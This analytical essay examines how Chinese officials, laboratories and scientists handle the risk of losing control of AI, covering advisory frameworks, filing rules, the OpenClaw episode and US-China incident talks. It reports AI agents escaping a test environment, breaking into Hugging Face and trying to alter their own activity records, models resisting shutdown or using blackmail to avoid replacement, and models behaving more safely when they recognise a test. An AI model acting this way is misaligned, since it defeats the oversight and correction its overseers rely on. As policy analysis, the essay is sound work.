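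The same document covers threats to ideological security, "cognitive warfare" and foreign export controls, which it classes as a safety risk inherent in AI. TC260 thus lists both the risk of AI escaping human beings and the risk of it escaping the order of state and society. A Korean commentary, OhmyNews' *China's Chilling AI Risk Warning*, draws too sharp a contrast when it attributes the first fear to Americans and the second to China, since it also reports that version 3.0 contains all the catastrophic risks that Americans discuss. The important question is then which items on the list become requirements.

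An advisory framework can become a requirement, as the question banks did when companies had to use them to file. The commentary describes a regular route in which a framework's contents enter national standards, then industry rules, then company practice. China already has a national guidance document on identities for agents. But in China National Radio's *What AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Focuses On* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, said that China still lacked routine professional testing for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Li Yangchun, of a state research institute that helped to draft the framework, described an evaluation system that combines companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. He also praised regulatory "sandboxes",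 which give companies room to make mistakes.

CAICT's report is the most technically detailed of these texts. It cites an experiment by Palisade Research, an American group, in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 tests, and a test scenario in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail 84 per cent of the time to avoid being replaced. It recommends that developers mislead a model about whether they are testing it, set traps that look like ordinary tasks, and monitor its reasoning as well as its answers. It also says that methods for identifying and testing AI risks are seriously inadequate. The report shows that experts inside the state understand loss of control well, so a lack of expertise can't explain why the binding rules don't address it.

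Emergency planning is less developed. The national emergency plan, which the leadership revised in early 2025, mentions AI security only briefly and gives no procedure for a system that resists shutdown. In July 2026 TC260 began recruiting companies to help write advisory guidance on managing emergencies in AI applications, which would add some practical detail to Xi's call for emergency response.

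A national AI law could make any of this compulsory, but the State Council dropped the draft from its plan in 2025. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 commits the state to improve how it monitors and assesses AI risks, but places no specific duties on laboratories. At the Wuzhen conference in November 2025, Li Mingzheng, the vice-minister of justice, promised to set legal "red lines and high lines" for AI. China Daily reported that Yang Jianwen, a deputy director of the CAC, named gaps in data security, biased algorithms and deepfakes as new technical risks at the same session.

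### Training and internal use

The generative AI measures exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public. The CAC's April 2023 draft had no such exemption. Regulators added it before issuing the final version in July, as the leadership eased its pressure on technology companies.

A Chinese laboratory could therefore train a powerful agent, let it write the laboratory's own software for a year and never file it with regulators. If a provider later opens a model to the public, the rules on training data apply, but they cover the data's source and content, not what the model can do. Wang Lihong's examples of loss of control, in which agents broke out of their test environments, come from the stage of development that the measures don't cover. A laboratory whose agent broke into another company's computers might face charges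 under China's hacking laws, but only after the break-in.

Rules on research ethics come closest to filling the gap. In 2023 the Ministry of Science and Technology and other bodies issued measures that cover research as well as products. Institutions that work on sensitive subjects must set up an ethics committee, and outside experts must check its decision on certain projects, including highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings where safety or health is at risk. In August 2025 MIIT and other departments published a draft specifically on AI ethics. An ethics committee might ask good questions about an agent before anyone trains it. But its members usually work for the institution whose projects they review, and the 2023 measures don't require them to test a model for dangerous abilities.

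### Would the censorship system catch a dangerous AI?

Some parts of the system would work as well against a runaway AI as against a chatbot that produces objectionable content. Through filing, the CAC learns which companies offer which models, so officials would know whom to contact. Inspectors can demand technical explanations, and regulators can suspend a service. Companies must also reassess a model after an important update, when new abilities are likely to appear. A government without such a system would have to build one during an emergency or rely on companies to cooperate.

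The test questions wouldn't help much in finding out whether an agent could copy itself, since a model could answer all 2,000 perfectly and still be able to do it. A refusal test measures what a model says in reply to a question, and the company passes if the model declines. To find out whether an agent could copy itself, a tester has to give it tools, a computer and a reason to escape, and then try hard to make it succeed.

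The pass marks are also too lenient for testing whether an AI can be controlled. A regulator can tolerate a chatbot that gives the wrong answer to 5 per cent of sensitive questions, because a censor can delete the answers. Under the same standard, an agent that sabotaged its own shutdown in 4 tests out of 100 would pass. Small tests can also miss rare failures. Suppose an agent tries to avoid shutdown once in every 1,000 tasks. A test of 300 tasks would miss this about 74 per cent of the time (0.999^300 ≈ 0.74). If customers then gave the agent a million tasks a day, it would try to avoid shutdown about 1,000 times a day.

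CAICT raises another problem with tests, citing research in which capable models behaved more safely when they seemed to recognise one. A model that has seen thousands of questions in the style of a government assessment might easily recognise the next one. This hardly matters for political speech, because censors also monitor what chatbots tell real users, but it would matter a great deal for an agent whose first serious misbehaviour could be irreversible.

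Officials could fix these weaknesses without a new law. TC260 could move its sentence on deception and self-copying into the chapters that companies must assess, and add tests for both behaviors. The CAC could make companies file a model once its abilities reach a set level, whatever the size of its audience. The system would then be a serious safeguard against loss of control, and few other governments could introduce one so quickly.

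TC260 has known about the danger since at least 2024, and the 2025 standard still uses the list of 31 risks. Leaders may not consider the danger urgent, or there may be no reliable tests to impose, as CAICT's complaint about testing methods suggests. A lack of tests would explain the missing pass marks but not the exemption for internal systems, because officials can ask a laboratory what it is training even if they don't know how to test it.

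Political habits could also narrow what officials look for. Grey (2025), in *Beijing Looks to Hard-Wire Party Values into AI Systems*, quotes Zhao Weidong, a deputy head of Beijing's propaganda department, calling on the authorities to stop technology "deviating from the correct orientation". Zhao was talking about algorithms that fail to spread socialist values, though an engineer might use nearly the same words about a model that pursues the wrong goal. An official with Zhao's job would probably look at a system's output before its behaviour.

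### Models that nobody can recall

The power to suspend a service does little about an open-weight model once other people have copies. The company can delete the original and the CAC can shut down its website, but the copies will keep working in other countries. Their owners can also retrain them, which often removes the safety behaviour that the developer trained in. Version 3.0's instructions for retiring an agent depend on the operator following them, and an open-weight model may have thousands of operators unknown to the developer.

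Chinese companies release open models at the frontier. In the first half of 2026, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and others published several with more than a trillion parameters, according to a state internet research centre's report described in United Daily News' *Mainland Generative AI Users Pass 700 Million* (2026). The report presents this as an achievement. CAICT is more doubtful, warning that openness makes misuse easier and that the usual methods of governance, and simple safeguards on a company's own servers, are hard to apply to open models.

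Open release of a model's parameters takes away very little of the Party's political control. The generative AI measures regulate services and contain nothing about publishing parameters. If a Chinese company builds a public chatbot on somebody else's model, the Basic Safety Requirements oblige it to use one on file with the regulator, and the chatbot must pass the same tests as any other. Chinese users' conversations therefore stay under supervision. Copies abroad may criticise the Party, but people there could already read such criticism. The Party does lose the ability to recall the model, which would matter only if the model itself became dangerous.

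The risk from today's open models is easy to exaggerate. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up about 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte each, so a copy needs several expensive servers and can't run hidden on a home computer. There is also no public evidence that a current open-weight model can survive on its own against people trying to remove it. But a developer can't withdraw an open model once it proves dangerous, so a government that feared escape would want someone to decide before each release whether the model is safe to publish permanently. The filing rules do not require that decision. China's tolerance of open release is the AI policy hardest to reconcile with a strong fear of losing control.

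### The centre and the localities

Beijing relies on local governments to carry out its rules. They have been building large numbers of AI computing centres, which shows how far they can stray from what Beijing wants. China's AI computing capacity grew by 177 per cent in the year to June 2026, according to the same internet research centre. In July the NDRC cited estimates that investment in computing networks would reach 4 trillion yuan, about 600 billion dollars, between 2026 and 2030, and urged builders to match their projects to demand.

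Many evidently did not. On 16 October 2026 Xi visited Ulanqab, a computing hub in Inner Mongolia, and warned against blind competition and development that ignores local conditions. In November Study Times, the newspaper of the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, cited his remarks in a critical commentary, as The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* reported. It said some localities had bought chips without properly assessing what customers needed. Some centres backed by local governments had mid-range and low-end chips that could not keep up with large AI models, while advanced computing power remained scarce. Nationwide, customers were using only 71.4 per cent of equipment racks. The newspaper warned that centres without enough business might never recover their costs, which would put pressure on local state-owned companies.

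The occupancy figure is weaker evidence of waste than it looks. The research firm SemiAnalysis points out that many older data centres can't house AI servers and are expensive to refit, so empty racks can exist alongside a real shortage. The commentary came out the day after the authorities announced an investigation of Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary, but they named no companies, so the announcement isn't evidence about computing centres.

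The complaint about the chips is harder to explain away. Local officials knew that Beijing wanted more computing power, and they built something that looked like it without having to defy the central government. A new computing centre is easy to photograph and count, but its usefulness becomes clear only later, perhaps after the official who approved it has moved to another post.

Local governments have similar reasons to welcome AI companies. In *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026), Beijing's city government boasts of more than 200 registered large models, 30 per cent of the national total. Shanghai offers companies vouchers towards the cost of computing power, training data and access to other firms' models, under a 2026 notice from the city's economy and informatisation commission. Yet companies file chatbots through their local cyberspace office, which also registers applications built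 on filed models, so an office in Beijing handles the registrations that the city government counts as achievements.

Those offices also answer to the CAC, and they probably take the most care over political content. If a local company's chatbot insulted Xi, anyone could take a screenshot, and the people who had approved the chatbot would have to explain themselves within hours. If an agent inside the same company were learning to evade its tests, the public would not see it, and the local office would have no filing to check. The city would also have an interest in the success of a promising company it had helped to fund.

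## How Chinese officials reacted when AI agents acted outside their instructions

In 2026 Chinese officials had to respond to AI agents that did things nobody had asked them to do. OpenClaw spread through China early in the year, and in the summer American companies disclosed that their agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. These episodes are the closest thing so far to a direct test of whether the Party fears AI it cannot control, though an imperfect one, because the most alarming agents belonged to companies outside Beijing's authority.

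### OpenClaw in the spring

In November 2025 the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw, free software that uses a language model to carry out tasks on the user's computer, such as clearing an inbox or checking in for a flight. Chinese users called using OpenClaw "raising lobsters", after its mascot. By mid-March the cloud businesses of Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, JD.com and Baidu had all adopted OpenClaw or a version of it, according to Fortune (2026).

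On 10 March CNCERT, the national computer emergency team, called the default security settings of the AI agent OpenClaw "extremely fragile" (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw*). It warned that attackers could use malicious plug-ins to steal keys and take over a machine. It also warned of "misoperation", in which the agent misreads a command and deletes emails or important production data (Global Times, 2026, *CNCERT issues risk alert on OpenClaw as AI agent goes viral*). Three days later a centre under the Ministry of Public Security warned that many copies were directly exposed to the internet, where hackers could easily find them (Zhao, 2026, *China's cybersecurity agency issues warning on AI agent OpenClaw*).

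Some state bodies went further than warnings. *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, describes notices to government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, against installing OpenClaw on office computers. Some employers also banned it from personal phones that used the company network, while others only required staff to get approval first. Several told employees who had already installed it to report this so that security staff could check the software and perhaps remove it. Only one source said the ban extended to the families of military personnel. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, but Reuters confirmed the warnings to staff with two sources of its own.

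Local governments were offering money for the same software that week. On 7 March Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, published draft measures with subsidies of up to 2 million yuan for projects and seed funding of up to 10 million. Two days later a high-tech zone in Wuxi proposed up to 5 million, according to Caixin Global (2026). On 10 March, the day of CNCERT's alert, Hefei proposed up to 10 million yuan for eligible projects, according to Jiemian's *Chinese cities race to attract AI startups amid OpenClaw boom*. Longgang also planned "Lobster service zones" where staff would install OpenClaw for free, according to Shenzhen Government Online. Most of these schemes were still drafts, so the sums are offers rather than actual spending.

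Keeping risky software out of a ministry while helping start-ups build on it is not necessarily inconsistent, but the pattern suggests that officials were worried about spies and hackers rather than agents escaping human control. The bans applied where secrets were kept, in banks, government offices and perhaps soldiers' homes. If officials had feared losing control of agents, they would have cared how many were running on the open internet, whoever owned them, and would have had reason to stop cities from paying for more.

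CNCERT's warning about misoperation is a partial exception, because an agent that deletes its owner's files is acting against its owner's wishes. The industry ministry, through its vulnerability database, also told users to give the agent as few permissions as possible and keep its activity logs on, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. These precautions limit what a hacker can do with an agent and what the agent can do by itself.

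Bloomberg also reported a worry in Beijing about "a loss of control over a potentially ground-breaking technology". This meant political control over an industry, since the article's next sentence is about the Party's campaign against internet companies such as Alibaba, which had gathered so much data that officials saw them as a threat to the government.

Kendra Schaefer, the Trivium analyst who doubted that the Party would hold back AGI, told Bloomberg that Chinese regulators usually respond to new technologies extraordinarily quickly, but that people were adopting agents even faster. The major cloud companies had already made OpenClaw available with one click when CNCERT issued its alert. Officials would have even less time to deal with an agent that spread by itself.

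In July officials issued another warning through the industry ministry's database, this time about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They said that some versions contained a "security backdoor" that could send users' locations and identifying details to Anthropic without their consent, according to ChinaTechNews' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026). Here they feared what a foreign company might learn through the agent.

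### American agents in the summer

That month OpenAI was testing how well about 1,200 of its agents could exploit software flaws. Some of them escaped their isolated test environment, communicated with one another and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to do this, and none of them alerted a person. *China on the Hugging Face Incident*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, also cites an independent investigation by the research group METR, which found that at least a fifth of the agents showed interest in altering the records of their own activity. OpenAI said the agents had become "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

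OpenAI's agents had acted against their makers' intentions, and nobody stopped them before they did damage. Hugging Face soon contained the attack, so the loss of control was temporary, but it was still much closer to the danger Musk and Tegmark described than an office assistant leaking information was.

Much of the Chinese coverage presented the incident as a story of national success. On 23 July, *Unprecedented AI Runaway Accident!* (People's Daily Online, 2026), in the site's Japanese edition, compared the incident to the film *The Terminator* and reported that Chinese AI had helped to resolve it. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), published the same day, quoted experts who argued that openness and cooperation would deal with AI risks better than technology barriers.

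There was some truth in this. Leading American models had refused to analyse data from the attack because they could not tell a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. A Hugging Face manager told CNBC that the model had helped the company contain the attack quickly. However, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel found no evidence in the investigators' reports that open models had provided much defence during the attack. ChinaTalk concludes that Hugging Face mostly used GLM-5.2 afterwards, to work out what had happened.

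Other state outlets took the agents themselves more seriously. *Who's watching the machines?* (2026), an article in the state magazine Beijing Review, called the rise of autonomous agents the most worrying development and described a gap in how governments oversee AI security. On 29 August Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper, stressed that no human had ordered the attack and asked how people could detect such behaviour in time. ChinaTalk found it remarkable that a state-directed newspaper gave so much space to an incident that had little to do with China, but noted that the report mentioned no possible policy measures.

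The same newspaper interviewed Huang Wenhong, a researcher at an institute under the industry ministry. He advised treating every agent as a potential "insider threat", the cybersecurity term for an employee who might betray an organisation, by restricting its privileges and isolating it automatically if it misbehaves. His advice therefore addresses the fear that AI will act on its own. The Party has long experience of watching its own officials for disloyalty, and those habits may suit this problem. But a security engineer in any country could have given the same advice.

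The clearest official reaction came at the CAC's press conference on 1 September, where Wang Lihong warned of "extreme" loss of control. According to a state television report carried by Guangming Online, a state news site, she said that several technology giants had recently disclosed cases of models going out of control, and that the risk called for high vigilance. She used *shikong* for AI systems that had themselves broken the limits people set, so she was clearly talking about AI escaping control, not people misusing it.

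The rest of her list was more conventional. She began the same item with a danger from people, saying that new models make cyberattacks easier. She also warned that attackers could use OpenClaw and similar agents to breach networks and steal information, according to Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*. Her speech launched an annual campaign to raise public awareness of cybersecurity, and the published text contains no new duty for Chinese laboratories.

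Two weeks later the foreign ministry responded to Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call for slower AI development, which Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had supported. On 14 September the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that spreading threat narratives and provoking confrontation would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*. Amodei had also described China's AI as a threat to American national security, so Guo's answer was not only about safety.

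That same day the government published version 3.0 of its safety framework, which discusses models that refuse to shut down. Beijing could therefore accept that AI might escape control without agreeing that anyone should slow down. This fits a New York Times report that, according to Business Report's summary, *US and China diverge on how best to manage AI's growing risks*, found that China has generally seen AI as manageable and its benefits as greater than its risks. The report also found that Chinese universities, government laboratories and companies are doing more research on the safety of advanced models, and that attention is shifting from what AI systems say to what they can do.

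Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, compares the situation to China's climate policy a decade ago. He argues that Beijing will not take meaningful action on AI safety until it sees it as a domestic priority. American accidents are unlikely to be enough to convince Chinese officials of that, since no similar accident at a Chinese laboratory is publicly known.

### Washington's response

The American companies, which had experienced the failures directly, reacted more sharply than either government. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September after its agents probed American government websites. President Trump rejected the executives' warnings on the same day as Guo. He told them not to kill the goose that laid the golden eggs and argued that their position would help China, according to *China* (2026), a Portuguese-language news report. Later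 that month he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

At the end of September, Trump and leading technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord. According to Lee and Hedlin in *What an AI Safety Channel Should Include*, it commits the companies to finding and fixing safety problems but does not require them to tell regulators or set deadlines for doing so.

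Trump thought a slowdown would benefit China, while Beijing saw it as an attempt to hold China back, the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes in The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). Both governments objected partly for these reasons, and fear of falling behind seems to have weighed heavily on both despite their different political systems.

In the summer of 2026, Chinese officials spoke more openly than Trump about the danger of AI agents acting outside their instructions, but companies can disregard both China's framework and the American accord without penalty. This suggests that the Party's priority on control did not make it much warier than other governments. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Beijing, because the agents that escaped belonged to American companies and Chinese regulators had no power to halt them. A similar accident at a Chinese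 company would be a better test.

### Looking for Chinese incidents

Chinese models have shown at least some similar behaviour. Thorbecke reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its isolated environment during a cybersecurity test. She does not suggest that it broke into anyone else's systems, so it was a smaller failure than the one in July.

The finding came from Frontier Security, an American company. Beijing can't easily suppress what foreigners learn from an open-weight model, but officials can still dismiss it. The last risk on Wang's list was "technological hegemony", and she accused certain countries of publishing false test reports to smear other countries' AI. Some foreign reports may deserve that criticism, but a regulator who expects smears from abroad may also ignore an accurate report.

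Even if no Chinese company had reported an escape like the one in July, there could be several reasons. Chinese companies might control their agents well, or their agents might be less capable and so less likely to get out. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to encounter the "type of risk" that worries American companies, and said that Chinese developers might need to speed up before they could "feel the risks". Companies might also miss escapes because they test less. OpenAI's agents got out during a demanding test of their hacking skills, and a laboratory that never runs such tests has fewer chances to see its agents misbehave.

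A company might also know about an escape and keep quiet. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a Chinese laboratory has had a serious incident. If the laboratory would disclose such an incident 80 per cent of the time, hearing nothing should lower the estimate to about 17 per cent. If it would disclose only 10 per cent of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 47 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why silence from a secretive system is weak evidence of safety. The Party has concealed disasters with other technologies, which makes the 10 per cent disclosure rate more realistic for a serious accident inside China.

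An absence of public complaints would be better evidence that Chinese agents have not attacked foreigners than that they have behaved well in China. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible, and a European or American company would have little reason to protect a Chinese laboratory whose agent had broken into its computers. A Chinese state bank might report such a break-in only to the authorities.

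American openness has limits too. No federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, although some states have passed reporting laws, Lee and Hedlin write. But after Hugging Face spoke out, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, were able to investigate and publish their findings, with a Chinese translation. Commenting on an American accident in July, Zhou Hongwei, a co-founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company Qihoo 360, wrote that disclosure of AI incidents needed to become more rigorous and separate confirmed facts from speculation, advice that would be at least as useful in China.

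### The incident channel

In September, at a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for their governments to contact each other about AI incidents, and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The two governments' announcements were nearly identical, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" or "SI", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese government wrote "AI", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). An American reference to "SI incidents" therefore doesn't mean the two leaders discussed machines more intelligent than people.

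In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state media report, quotes him as also expecting the two countries to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release. On 19 November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, where Xi called for cooperation against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

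The next day Bessent said Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If his account is accurate, this covers more decisions than the 2024 agreement between Xi and Biden, which was limited to nuclear weapons. But "involved" is weaker than "control", since an officer who glances at a machine's recommendation and approves it is involved in the decision but may not control it.

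The US-China channel could be useful if an AI agent escaped. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, gives the example of agents that get into sensitive infrastructure in the other country. It is unclear how Beijing or Washington would show that this was not a deliberate attack. Party leaders have good reason to want a solution, because a runaway agent from one country in the other's power grid could look like an act of war. They could want the channel for this reason without believing that AI might ever take power from them.

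How well the plan will work depends on details that the September announcements left out. Stephen Wu, an investor who commented on the plan, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. Thorbecke notes that China declined a call from the Pentagon over a crisis line during the 2023 spy-balloon dispute. China might not answer a call about an AI system either, though it has more to lose by ignoring a system that is still spreading.

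Lee and Hedlin point out that leading AI companies in both countries don't currently give their governments the information that the channel would need. They write that China's CAC recently required behavioural controls, safety tests and safeguards against loss of control. If this binds companies, it would be a major change from the rules on public chatbots, but they may be referring to the advisory framework. They add that China has no specialised central body for AI safety and that several agencies share the responsibility. A Chinese official can warn Washington about a runaway agent only if the company that built it has reported the problem and the report has reached that official.

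## What Chinese AI scientists and laboratories say and do

Even if no Chinese company reports an AI escape, Party leaders could learn about the danger from scientists. Many Chinese scientists know the subject well, and some run state laboratories or sit on government committees. Several have warned publicly that people might lose control of advanced AI. Others, with posts at least as senior, think this fear is a poor reason to slow AI development.

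### Scientists who warn

Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, is the only winner in China of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Zhang Yaqin is the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. In October 2023 they joined Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI scientists in North America, in starting the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The group has since met in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. Xue Lan, the government adviser who later explained Xi's words in the People's Daily, attended the Beijing meeting in March 2024. So did Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. They helped to draft a statement on red lines for AI, according to Bit Wise (2024), in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?*

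The statement from the April 2026 London meeting, reproduced in full in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin* (2026), is mostly about misuse. The signatories expected groups with very few resources to gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year, and feared that biological attacks would follow. They mentioned loss of control over increasingly autonomous AI only in the last paragraph, among more distant risks. But they also asked governments to set legal thresholds at which developers must test a model and, if necessary, delay its release. They thought this especially important for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after release. Such thresholds would restrict companies like Moonshot AI, yet a Tsinghua institute was able to publish the demand in Chinese on its own website.

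Other scientists have worried about AI escaping control for longer. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* traces the views of Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), back to a 2015 article about machines that might surpass the human brain. In 2021 he and six co-authors, including Gao Wen, published a paper on the dangers of AGI, one of which was that it could evade human control. In 2023 Huang signed the same open letter as Musk, which called for a six-month pause. He has since said that the answer to a sharp spear is a stronger shield, and has called for investing as much in dealing with AI's risks as in developing it. BAAI has not produced much safety research.

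Zhang Bo, who helped found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978, told the Wuzhen conference in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines with still rudimentary intelligence. He was talking about neural networks that their makers cannot reliably direct, using "loss of control" in a broad sense that also covers ordinary faults. He is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, which gives him a reason to stress the danger.

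Logogram doubts that such warnings are meant for foreign audiences, as foreigners sometimes suspect, because most of them come from Chinese-language platforms and from speeches to Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad. Some scientists may talk about AI safety to look farsighted, but that would still mean they expect to be respected for it.

Will Knight attended BAAI's June 2026 conference in Beijing for WIRED. The headline of his article, *I Met With China's Top AI Experts. They're Freaking Out, Too*, overstates what he described. The participants thought criminals using AI for cyberattacks were a more likely danger than a rebellion by AI, according to *The World Awaits an AI Catastrophe* (2026), a Polish account of the article published by Spider's Web. *The US and China Fight over Everything Except AI Risk* (Bai, 2026) reports that Lin Yun, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University,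 expected hackers to gain an advantage at first and defenders to benefit later.

On a WIRED podcast, Knight said that the researchers he met were also worried about agents "running amok", partly because they had watched so many people adopt OpenClaw and then seen how it could go wrong. Some mentioned automated trading systems that might cause a financial crash. He thought accidents of this kind worried them more than AI taking over. Later in the summer he visited a scientist at Fudan University in Shanghai who studies whether agents will copy themselves to other machines, look for resources and adapt to escape control. The scientist has found that models will do this with a little nudging. He wants to prevent such escapes and hopes to work with American researchers.

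These scientists fear both misuse of AI and AI escaping human control, and most consider misuse the more urgent danger. They describe misuse as a threat to hospitals, power grids and banks. They rarely mention forged videos of Party leaders, the kind of threat that tops Chen Yixin's list.

### The case against slowing down

In early December 2026, a forum at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology discussed the American executives' calls to slow down. Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory, a research centre in Shenzhen, and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, told the audience that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not hold back progress over any single worry, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. He wanted regulators to concentrate on making AI trustworthy and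 to apply any limits to systems that could go beyond their original design or rewrite their own goals.

Gao's exception covers AI that people can't control, so he was not dismissing that danger. As a co-author of the 2021 paper, he has thought about it longer than most officials. He differs from Yao and Zhang Yaqin over how much to restrict AI before anyone has shown that a particular system is dangerous. His rule requires someone to find out in time which systems can change their own goals. Xue Lan, who moderated the session, pointed out that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. If Xue is right, a rule like Gao's might not take effect until the system it was meant for already exists.

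Gong Ke, who heads a state-linked institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and the market, not powerful people with vested interests, should decide the pace of AI development. He called AI a human-built engineering system and compared it to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation. The comparison supports more caution than he may have intended. Aviation regulators approve a new design before any passengers fly in it and can ground every aircraft of that type after a crash, whereas Chinese regulators do not approve the AI agents that laboratories use internally. Gong also called for mandatory incident reporting, which would give Beijing some of the information it would need to use the hotline with Washington.

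Gong's remark about vested interests reflects a common suspicion in China. Amodei had asked for both a slower pace and tighter curbs on Chinese model makers in the same essay. China Daily called the executives' proposals a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, as The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call* reports. Senior executives in China's AI industry have generally not asked for a slowdown on safety grounds, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. By the autumn of 2026, a Chinese scientist who called for a pause would have seemed to be helping foreign competitors, which would deter many people even if no censor objected.

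Some people in China doubt the danger because they are so confident in the state. In *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026, reprinted from the New York Times), Lily Kuo suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and arresting those responsible. One interviewee told her the authorities could cut off a whole city's electricity and take away people's phones. According to Minval's Russian-language summary, *China Isn't Afraid of an AI "Doomsday"*, the same interviewee asked how anybody could convince the Party that something living inside a computer was a threat to it.

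This view is nearly the opposite of what Musk and Tegmark expected the Party to think. It comes from outside the leadership, so it doesn't show what Xi thinks. It is also a poor reason to feel safe, because a power cut works only if officials know which building to disconnect, and it wouldn't stop copies running abroad.

Liang Fang, who leads AI safety work at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Kuo that people in China see technology as a companion, not as a creation that turns on its maker, because Chinese tradition stresses the unity of heaven and humanity. Logogram calls it silly to assume that China has no debate about AI risk, since Chinese researchers have read the same science fiction as everyone else and many follow the arguments on foreign platforms. The careers of Huang and Yao fit Logogram's view better. Culture may affect how the public reacts, but it has not kept China's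 leading scientists from worrying about AI risk.

### Two university reports on advanced AI

Chinese academics also write reports about AI that is more capable than people. These reports discuss the danger of losing control of such AI, and they do so within an official framework of national development.

In July 2026 a team at Fudan University released *Changing Risks and Ethical Responses in the Age of Superintelligence* (Yang Qingfeng and colleagues, 2026) for a forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Xi spoke that month. The team writes that superintelligence is becoming a real problem rather than an imagined one, and that it raises the question of whether humans can keep overall control. They criticise three common assumptions: that AI develops continuously from narrow systems to superintelligence, that regulators can sort it into clear levels of risk, and that it is only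 a tool. They argue that a government relying on these assumptions will look for familiar risks with known probabilities, when superintelligence may change the relationship between people and machines altogether.

Their remedy is a kind of contract between humans and AI systems. Software would monitor for ethical conflicts, suspend the AI when it found one and leave the decision to people. The proposal leaves out the hardest part of the problem, because it assumes that the AI will let itself be suspended, and an agent that refuses to shut down might well refuse this too.

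The report's main case, an American who became emotionally attached to a chatbot and killed himself, is also quite far from an uncontrollable machine. His father is suing Google. Yang Qingfeng and colleagues use the case to argue that AI can change people's feelings and judgement through a relationship with them. Elsewhere they compare superintelligence owned by multinational technology companies to Leviathan, the all-powerful sovereign in Thomas Hobbes's political theory. Party officials would easily recognise that threat, since they have already reined in companies that seemed too powerful. The team also says that its work on AI ethics ultimately serves China's aim of becoming a leading power in science and technology.

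In June 2026 Tsinghua CISS published a collection of essays on AI in China and the United States. In one, Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University, points out that China's strategy documents don't explicitly use the term AGI. He says the American approach centres on models, with a few large companies pushing capabilities as far as they can, while China treats general AI as infrastructure and tries to spread it through factories, services and government. Lu thinks the American path may produce breakthroughs sooner but risks instability and dependence on a single technique. He considers the Chinese path more stable and controllable, though harder to coordinate and possibly slower.

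If Lu is right, Beijing might avoid the most dangerous systems without being especially afraid of them, because it wants something else from AI. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) similarly finds that officials in Beijing talk less about a race to AGI than their American counterparts and more about uses in industry. But spreading agents through the economy would make more organisations depend on systems that might misbehave. Chinese companies have also built very large models, and national strategy documents are not a reliable guide to what those companies are trying to build.

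### How scientists' advice reaches leaders

Scientists who worry about loss of control have several ways to tell the government. Xue Lan, who chairs the committee on AI governance, is also a counsellor of the State Council. Tsinghua CISS does research for the ministries of foreign affairs, science and finance. It has also held 14 rounds of talks with Brookings since 2019, and Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, reports that such unofficial exchanges cover loss of control.

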